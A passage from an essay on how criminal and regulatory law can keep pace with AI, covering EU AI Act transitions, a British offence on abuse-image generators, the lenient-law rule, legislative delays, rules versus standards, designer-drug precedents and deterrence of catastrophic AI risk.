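Developers who placed a general-purpose model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, instead of being exempt. These duties are easier to apply to open-weight models than a recall would be, because most of them concern matters such as documentation, which a developer can write without retrieving anyone's copy of the model.

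### British offences on image generators

Britain has criminalised possession of some AI tools. Section 72 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it an offence in England and Wales to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a tool made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images. A "tool" can be a program, electronic information or a service, so the offence can cover a model's files. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

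The offence covers an image model that someone has adapted, through further training, to produce abuse images, but not an ordinary model that someone could merely misuse. Someone who made an adapted model in 2024 cannot be guilty of the new offence of making it, but can be guilty of possessing it if they still have it when the offence takes effect.

People have a defence if they did not know, and had no reason to suspect, what the tool was. They also have one if somebody sent it to them unasked and they did not keep it for an unreasonable time. A site that stores users' files is not liable if it did not know about the tool when the user uploaded it and removes it promptly after finding out.

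The Crime and Policing Act 2026 became law on 29 April 2026, but section 72 did not take effect that day. Under section 255, a government minister sets the start date by regulations. The first regulations brought only some parts of the Act into force on 29 June, according to DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's briefing for police. In late July, the official legislation website still listed section 72 as "prospective", with no start date. Possession is a crime only from the start date, so people who rely on news reports that Parliament has banned something can easily get the date wrong.

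The same Act separately makes it an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply nudification tools, but not to possess them, according to the government's summary, *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) introduces police guidance on this offence, published in October. In the hospital example, the person who merely keeps a copy would be guilty under a law modelled on section 72 but not under one modelled on the nudification offence.

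### How much time should people get?

Section 72 contains no defence for someone who obtained a tool before the offence took effect, although the regulations may add transitional provisions. People therefore have a grace period between April and the start date to delete any tools they have. Barbour had the same kind of warning between November 1915 and May 1916.

The right length for a transition period depends on what people have to do to comply. Deleting a file takes a minute, whereas retraining a model or reconstructing records of its training data can take months. The EU gave companies that already sold AI image and text generators four months to add machine-readable marks to the output, and it gave developers of older general-purpose models two years to meet their duties.

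A grace period can also encourage the conduct that the legislature wants to stop. If a ban covers only new releases, a developer has a reason to publish an open-weight model just before the ban starts, and nobody can undo the release. A possession ban doesn't encourage people to acquire copies beforehand, because keeping them soon becomes illegal. Legislators who expect a rush of releases could ban hosting from the same date, or start the release ban almost immediately.

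### When the law becomes milder

Under the rule of the more lenient law, a defendant can benefit even from a milder law that did not last, as *Scoppola v. Italy (No. 2)* (2009) shows. Franco Scoppola killed his wife in September 1999, when the crime carried a life sentence. In January 2000, a new law limited the sentence to thirty years for defendants who accepted a simplified trial. Scoppola accepted one and received thirty years that November. On the day he was sentenced, an emergency decree made life sentences possible again in cases like his, and an appeal court later imposed one.

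The European Court of Human Rights held, by eleven votes to six, that Scoppola was entitled to the thirty-year limit. If the criminal law changes between the act and the final judgment, courts must apply the version most favourable to the defendant. The law that helped Scoppola was in force for less than a year, after he committed the crime and before the appeal court sentenced him.

Suppose a European country makes it a crime in 2027 to release a model above a certain size without safety tests, and a manager does so in 2028. In 2029 the legislature raises the size limit, so the manager's model would no longer need tests. In 2030, after an accident, it lowers the limit again. If the manager's appeal is still pending, the court should apply the 2029 version and acquit.

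The Danish case about entering a conflict zone shows that the reason for the change matters. If the legislature raised the limit because it decided that smaller models were safe enough, the manager should benefit. But if it required the tests only until hospitals fixed a particular weakness, and they have since fixed it, the court could treat the repeal as a response to changed circumstances and uphold the conviction.

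American law gives defendants less protection, because a federal statute from 1871 normally preserves the old penalty for earlier acts unless Congress decides otherwise. Prohibition was an exception. After a constitutional amendment repealed it in December 1933, the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Chambers* (1934) that prosecutors could not continue a pending case about possessing and transporting liquor. Annenberg Classroom's *After Repeal, Liquor Prosecutions Halted* notes that the ruling did not settle what should happen to people already convicted.

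Postponing a duty that has not yet begun, as the EU did with its high-risk duties, does not raise this issue, because nobody can have broken it.

The change to the AI Act's duty on *AI literacy*, meaning staff's understanding of the AI they use, is different because that duty was already in force before the amendment, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* points out. Companies originally had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Since July 2026 they have had to take measures to support its development, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Suppose a company ran a short course in 2025 that left many employees confused. If a national authority now tried to fine it for that year, the company could argue that the milder version should apply.

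Whether that argument would succeed depends partly on whether the fine counts as criminal. In *BAJI Trans* (2025), a case about a fine over a lorry's tachograph, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that the Charter's rule on applying the more lenient law can cover administrative fines that are criminal in nature. The AI Act's largest fines are very probably criminal in nature.

The law is less settled for smaller fines, such as one for poor staff training or a late report. Italy's Constitutional Court held in 2016 that the Strasbourg case law does not extend the rule to every administrative penalty, but in 2019 it applied the rule to heavy fines for insider trading. National courts could therefore disagree about whether a modest AI fine is punitive enough for the rule to apply. The rule would not help a company challenge an order to withdraw a dangerous system if the order's purpose was to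 prevent harm rather than to punish.

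## Which kinds of law can keep pace with AI capabilities?

The EU amended its AI Act two years after it came into force, and other legislatures will have to revise their AI laws too. The amount of harm that goes unpunished before a new law takes effect depends partly on how quickly legislators work and how soon their laws go out of date.

### How long legislation takes

The table dates three AI harms from an early press report that brought them to public attention. The harm itself may have begun earlier.

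| Harm and place | Early report | Law passed | Law in force | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing sexual deepfakes of adults, England and Wales | December 2017 | October 2023 | January 2024 | 6 years 1 month |
| Chatbot companions and suicide, California | March 2023 | October 2025 | January 2026 | 2 years 10 months |
| Biased hiring software, Colorado | October 2018 | May 2024 | June 2026 at the earliest | At least 7 years 8 months |

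The deepfake report was about a Reddit user who was posting pornographic videos with celebrities' faces on other people's bodies. In 2023 a Belgian newspaper described the suicide of a man who had confided in a chatbot for weeks. California now requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. The hiring report was about an experimental Amazon tool that marked down women's CVs. Colorado's Act requires "reasonable care" against discrimination by high-risk AI systems, but the state has delayed it until at least June 2026, according to LawAI, a research institute.

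Three examples cannot establish an average, and the delay depends heavily on the place chosen. Virginia extended its law on intimate images to deepfakes in July 2019, only 19 months after the Reddit story. The delay also depends on the starting date. The EU's nudification ban took eleven months counting from the Grok scandal, but more than seven years from the first notorious app.

In England, nearly all the delay came before Parliament passed the law, and only three months of it came after. Legislatures are active on AI, though. American state legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, by LawAI's count.

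A long delay in passing new law doesn't always leave a legality gap, because existing law may already cover the harm. Ordinary discrimination law, for example, already applied to an employer who rejected women because of a computer's score. The Federal Communications Commission ruled that a 1991 statute covered AI voices eighteen days after the fake Biden calls went out in 2024. It could act that quickly because it was interpreting an existing law.

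### How fast capabilities change

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures how well they can break into simulated company networks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended one. AISI then built harder networks. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that in every completed run, two OpenAI models had broken into the hardest of these, which had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in.

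*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI had spent five months building that test and that the models solved it the first time AISI used it. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," wrote AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete. The result doesn't show what an ordinary customer could do, because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The test also had a configuration error, and nobody was defending the network.

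AISI also tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete by themselves. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and two later models exceeded both trends. A law that took effect two years after the first report would be quick compared with those in the table. In that time, task length would grow eightfold at the slower rate and about 34-fold at the faster one. Nobody knows whether either rate will last, and longer tasks do not translate directly into more harm.

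Such progress does little to make the offence of breaking into a computer outdated, because the offence covers an intruder who uses a very good AI model as well as one who uses a stolen password. But it can quickly make a law outdated if the law describes the technology. If a statute had required developers to report any model that could break into the network AISI used in April, the strongest models would have passed that test easily by December, and the test would no longer have helped a regulator tell a dangerous model from a more dangerous one.

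Legislatures also have less time to act on open-weight models, which nobody can recall once they are released. In AISI's 2025 evaluations, these models trailed the best closed models on cyber tasks by six to ten months, and AISI has since found a narrower gap. A legislature that waits to see what a closed model can do may have less than half a year before a similar model is free to download.

### The price of writing a rule

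Whether to write a detailed law for a technology that changes as fast as AI depends partly on cost. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) gives the standard economic analysis. Rules usually cost more to write, because officials have to investigate the subject and settle the content in advance. Standards usually cost more to use, because people need more advice before they act and a court has to work out afterwards what the standard required. The more often a question comes up, the stronger the case for settling it in advance with a rule.

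The numbers here are invented. Suppose a regulator would spend £10 million working out exactly how developers must test AI agents before selling them to hospitals. The alternative is to write "test adequately", which costs almost nothing to write but £0.5 million more each time somebody has to apply it. The rule pays for itself once

n × £0.5 million = £10 million, so n = 20.

The rule becomes cheaper than the standard once there are more than 20 cases. A "case" here includes any time a company pays lawyers and engineers to decide what adequate testing means, even if nobody goes to court.

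Now suppose eight cases arise each year. The rule needs two and a half years to reach 20 cases, so it is a bad investment if new kinds of agent make it useless after 18 months. Over six years there would be 48 cases, with these costs:

| Approach | Writing | Extra cost of use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | £0 | £24 million | £24 million |
| Rule that lasts six years | £10 million | £0 | £10 million |
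| Rule rewritten from scratch every 18 months | £40 million | £0 | £40 million |
| Rule with three updates at £2 million each | £16 million | £0 | £16 million |

Lawmakers have reason to prefer a broad standard to a detailed rule that will soon be outdated, unless someone can easily update the rule. This is the economic argument for letting a regulator amend technical details without a new statute.

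These calculations leave out how people behave. Kaplow points out that people are more likely to comply with the law when they can easily find out what it requires. If half the developers misunderstand "test adequately" and a patient dies, saving £16 million by choosing the standard over constant rewriting may not seem worthwhile. Kaplow also separates the choice between rules and standards from the choice between simple and complex laws. A rule can make many distinctions, as tax codes do, and a standard can ignore relevant ones, so the common objection that rules are crude does not always hold.

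Under the legality principle, a criminal law must reach a minimum of clarity, so legislators cannot trade clarity against cost as freely as this model assumes. The principle does not rule out every standard, since people go to prison for gross negligence, which is one. But people already knew that they must not kill carelessly, and judges had two centuries of cases to draw on. A new crime of "inadequate testing" would have neither advantage, so a legislature might have to write a detailed rule even where the model favours a standard.

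### Changing the law too often

Constantly updating the law can also be wasteful. *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering* (Shavell 2008) gives the example of a factory that installed a smoke scrubber five years ago to comply with the rules of the time. A new factory should have to use the better and cheaper scrubber now on sale. But making the old factory switch may be wasteful, because its owner would have to pay for a second scrubber and the public would gain only the extra reduction in smoke.

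The argument applies only to precautions that last. A company must repeat other precautions anyway, such as inspecting a tank for leaks, so the law can change how often it inspects as soon as the risk changes. Many AI precautions are also repeated. A developer tests each new model, and using a harder test next time doesn't waste the last one. Secure buildings and trained staff are more like the scrubber because they last longer.

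Shavell's argument partly supports the EU's exemption for high-risk systems already on the market. But he also criticises American law for exempting old, dirty power plants for so long that owners kept them running and substantially modified them without losing the exemption. The EU's exemption at least ends when a system's design changes significantly.

Some economists would reduce the harm from delay in another way, by making new laws retroactive. Kaplow argued in a 1986 article that people should have a reason to anticipate desirable changes in the law. Adler explains in *Legal Transitions* that, on this view, relief for people who acted under the old law weakens that reason, and full retroactivity may be justified. For example, an AI company that expected to be held liable in 2029 for what it did in 2026 would take care before the statute was passed.

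The incentive would work only if companies could guess what the later law would be. They might expect a ban on using AI to make nude images of strangers, but they could hardly predict the exact number of tests an AI agent must pass before a hospital can use it. Adler, who shares the economists' view that policy should promote welfare, imagines a regulator that applies a new directive to past conduct, fining people for what it now forbids and refunding fines for what it now allows. Some people would pay fines they could otherwise have avoided, and others would escape injury. Adler admits not knowing whether the result would be better overall. In Europe such fines would usually count as criminal, so the ban on retroactive punishment would prevent a legislature from adopting the scheme.

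### What happened with designer drugs

Legislators have more experience with recreational drugs, which also change faster than statutes. A chemist can alter part of a banned molecule to make a drug that has much the same effect but is not on the list of banned drugs. After Britain banned the stimulant mephedrone in April 2010, sellers moved to a related one, naphyrone, which Britain banned that July. In 2014 the EU's early warning system recorded 101 new drugs, about two a week.

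The United States had tried to deal with the variants in advance. Under a 1986 law, prosecutors can treat a drug as banned if its chemical structure is "substantially similar" to that of a seriously restricted drug, its effect is similar or stronger, and the seller intends people to consume it. But chemists can disagree about what counts as "substantially" similar. In *United States v. Forbes* (1992), a federal judge in Colorado found the law too vague to apply to one drug for this reason. Most courts have upheld the law, but a jury's finding that a drug is an analogue does not bind the next jury, so prosecutors may have to bring in chemists again for the same drug, which is the cost per case in Kaplow's model.

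In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court considered what a seller must know to be convicted. Stephen McFadden had supplied a video shop in Virginia with stimulant powders known as bath salts, labelled as not for human consumption. The justices held unanimously that prosecutors must prove either that the seller knew the drug laws covered the substance, or that he knew the features that made it an analogue, even if he had never heard of the 1986 law. They added that this requirement reduces any problem of vagueness.

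Since November 2011, a British minister has been able to ban a new drug for up to a year while expert advisers study it. The ban lapses unless Parliament approves it within forty days, not counting long recesses. It covers making, importing and supplying the drug, but not possessing it for personal use. The first such ban, in April 2012, was on methoxetamine, a substitute for ketamine, and a permanent ban followed the next year. This process is much quicker than passing an Act of Parliament, but sellers could still switch to a new drug that wasn't yet banned.

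In 2016 Britain began banning new drugs by their effect instead of trying to name each one. The Psychoactive Substances Act bans the supply of anything that affects a person's mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. It exempts alcohol, nicotine, caffeine, food, medicines and drugs that older law already controls.

The Home Office found in 2018 that the general ban had largely stopped shops from selling these drugs. In the national crime survey, the share of adults under 60 who had used one in the past year fell from 0.7 to 0.4 per cent in the year after the ban. But the survey covers households, so it misses prisoners and people sleeping rough, among whom the use of synthetic cannabis was a serious problem. Deaths involving new drugs in England and Wales halved from 123 in 2016 to 61 in 2017, then rose to 125 in 2018. Parliament had also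 tightened the older law on synthetic cannabis in December 2016, so the effects of the two measures are hard to separate.

People still argued over the ban's wording, despite its breadth. In 2017, two trials of people selling nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, collapsed because experts said it was an exempt medicine. The Court of Appeal rejected that defence later that year. In 2023 the government put the gas on the old list after all, mainly so that police could act against possession.

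### Three models for an AI law

Suppose a country bans a named open-weight model that is good at attacking hospitals, along with any "substantially similar" model. The ban clearly covers a copy with a few altered parameters. But a new model trained from scratch may have the same abilities and a quite different structure, so the law should compare what the models can do. Experts would then disagree about which tests to use and how close the scores must be.

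A knowledge requirement like the one in *McFadden* would protect a developer who did not know what the model could do. It would also give developers a reason not to find out, as the manslaughter ruling in *Rose* does, so the country would need a separate duty to test.

A temporary order would suit an AI product that appears suddenly and spreads fast. An official could ban its supply for a year while the legislature decides whether to make the ban permanent. The order could not cover anything people did before it took effect, and it would do little once thousands of people had downloaded the files.

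The general ban is the hardest to apply to AI. It worked against head shops because nearly everything they sold as "plant food" or "bath salts" was meant to intoxicate, and a short list of exemptions covered the rest. A ban on every AI system "capable of causing serious harm" would cover most general-purpose models, and it would have to exempt much of the economy. A ban on a function works better if the function has few legitimate uses. The EU's nudification ban takes this form, and a developer cannot avoid it by changing the app's name or the underlying model.

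AI developers mostly change their products because customers want better ones, whereas drug sellers changed theirs to escape the law. An AI rule may therefore go out of date even if every company obeys it in good faith, and drafting it more carefully to stop evasion will not prevent this.

### Lists that officials can change

The European Commission can update some of the technical content of the EU AI Act. It can add a use to the high-risk list if the use falls within an area the list already covers, such as employment, and is at least as risky as the uses already listed. It can also change the computing threshold above which the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk, which was originally 10²⁵ operations. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, each have three months to object to a change and can extend that period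 by three months. By contrast, California's technology department must recommend changes to the definitions in SB 53 every year, but only the legislature can make them.

The Commission could change a threshold within about a year, faster than any legislature in the first table acted. But a model's cyber abilities could double more than once in that time if AISI's estimates held.

The Commission cannot add to the AI Act's list of banned practices, which carry the Act's highest fines. It can only review the list and propose changes, so the nudification ban had to go through Parliament and the member states. The EU has accepted some delay so that elected politicians decide what to forbid outright.

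The main objection to a wider power is that unelected officials would be creating crimes. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), a couple convicted of making a designer drug called Euphoria argued that Congress could not let the Attorney General ban drugs temporarily. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, because Congress had confined the power to imminent hazards to public safety and listed the factors to consider. But in *Gundy v. United States* (2019), three justices thought Congress had gone too far when it let the Attorney General decide whether people convicted before a sex offender registration law had to comply with it. Justice Gorsuch objected in his dissent that one official could both write a criminal law and enforce it.

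Germany's Federal Constitutional Court is stricter. In 2016 it struck down a beef-labelling offence because parliament had let a ministry decide which breaches of EU labelling rules were crimes. A German statute that imposed prison for breaking "whatever AI safety requirements the minister designates" would probably fail for the same reason.

Companies may also struggle to follow a list that changes every few months, and they have fair notice only if they can find the version in force on a given day. Officials can remove an item as easily as they add one, perhaps after lobbying by the companies concerned. The FTC's reversal over Rytr illustrates how much can depend on who is in office.

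These objections are strong when officials define what people may go to prison for, but much weaker when they adjust the threshold at which companies must file a report. Britain's temporary drug orders are a reasonable compromise because they expire, require parliamentary approval and do not make simple possession a crime.

### Principles first and rules later

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that legislators first regulate the most advanced AI systems through broad principles, such as a duty to reduce risks "to an acceptable level", and replace these with more specific rules as knowledge improves. The principles resemble Kaplow's standards, except that the company first decides how to comply and a regulator then checks its decision.

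One paper examines nine safety practices to see how specific the law could be about each. Regulators can already specify what information developers must report about their models, but they should be much vaguer about how to prevent misuse, because the techniques keep changing. A law that required today's method of training models to refuse dangerous requests might stop a company from adopting a better one.

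Vague duties alone would leave companies to judge their own compliance, so the proposal depends on close supervision. Before releasing a system, developers might have to submit a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough. Some regulators might work permanently in the developers' offices. Schuett and colleagues also want governments to hire experts urgently, because officials need to understand a safety case before they can reject it.

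They openly assume, among other things, that safety practices are still immature, that developers know more than regulators, that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules, and that large developers can cope with legal uncertainty. They accept that anyone who rejects these assumptions might prefer more rules from the start. The last assumption is the most doubtful for criminal law, because it is unfair to leave an engineer unsure whether she will go to prison, even if a large company can cope with not knowing whether it will owe a fine.

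A regulator can apply the proposal and still give fair notice. If it finds a company's testing inadequate, it can order the company to run a particular test by a particular date, and penalise it only for disobeying. The regulator then gets its authority to act from the principle, while the order specifies what the company must do. The FTC's order in *LabMD* failed to do this because it was as vague as the statute.

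Legislators have since adopted parts of this approach. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains in more detail how to do this. California and New York have adopted the reporting rules that Schuett and colleagues thought were ready, requiring large developers to publish safety plans. LawAI thinks the two laws are becoming a national standard in practice. But neither state has adopted the principle that was supposed to come first, which is that developers must keep risks to an acceptable level, and New York removed the provision that came closest to it.

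Governments have also become better at judging models. Constantin reports that AISI tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before its release. OpenAI itself rated the model's cyber capability "Critical" and launched it. AISI has no power to stop a launch, so the test is evidence that a government can acquire the expertise to judge models, but not that it can use that expertise to enforce anything.

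The second half of the sequence is less certain. Schuett and colleagues expect rules to become possible as good practice emerges. That happened with cars and aircraft, whose basic designs settled. If AI capabilities keep accelerating, a practice may be obsolete by the time regulators understand it well enough to write it into a rule.

### When the first harm could be a catastrophe

A standard becomes clearer as courts decide cases, and a list grows as officials learn of new products. Both methods work only if society can withstand the early harms. If an AI system could help somebody start a pandemic or shut down a country's power supply, there may be no later case in which to apply what courts and officials learned from the first.

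In Kaplow's model, the choice between a rule and a standard depends on how often people need to know what the law requires. Developers need to know this every time they release an AI model, and there may be dozens of such decisions a year even if none ever ends in disaster. The rarity of catastrophes is therefore not a reason to choose a standard.

Punishment after a catastrophe is a weak deterrent to carelessness. Suppose a manager can bring a release forward by skipping a safety test, which creates a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster. If the disaster would certainly lead to thirty years in prison, the expected sentence is

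30 years × 1/10,000 = about one day.

Now suppose that skipping the test is itself a crime, with a one-year sentence and a 1 in 5 chance that an inspector finds out, so the expected sentence is 73 days. These numbers are invented too, and few people calculate their conduct this way. But the manager has much more reason to worry about the inspector than about a disaster that will almost certainly not happen. Neither a perfectly drafted offence of causing a catastrophe nor the power to create one retroactively would change that.

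Punishment is unlikely to deter someone who wants a catastrophe and expects to die in it. Criminal law is still useful against such a person, because if possessing a pathogen or preparing an attack is already an offence, the police can search a house and make an arrest before anybody is hurt.

The most useful criminal offences for regulating developers are probably narrow ones that a person can commit long before any disaster, such as hiding a dangerous test result from a regulator or releasing a model against an official order. A legislature can define these offences clearly without predicting what the next model will be able to do. An order to halt a release will come too late unless the regulator has seen the model before it is released. The regulator may also halt a harmless model by mistake, so the developer should be able to challenge the order quickly in court.
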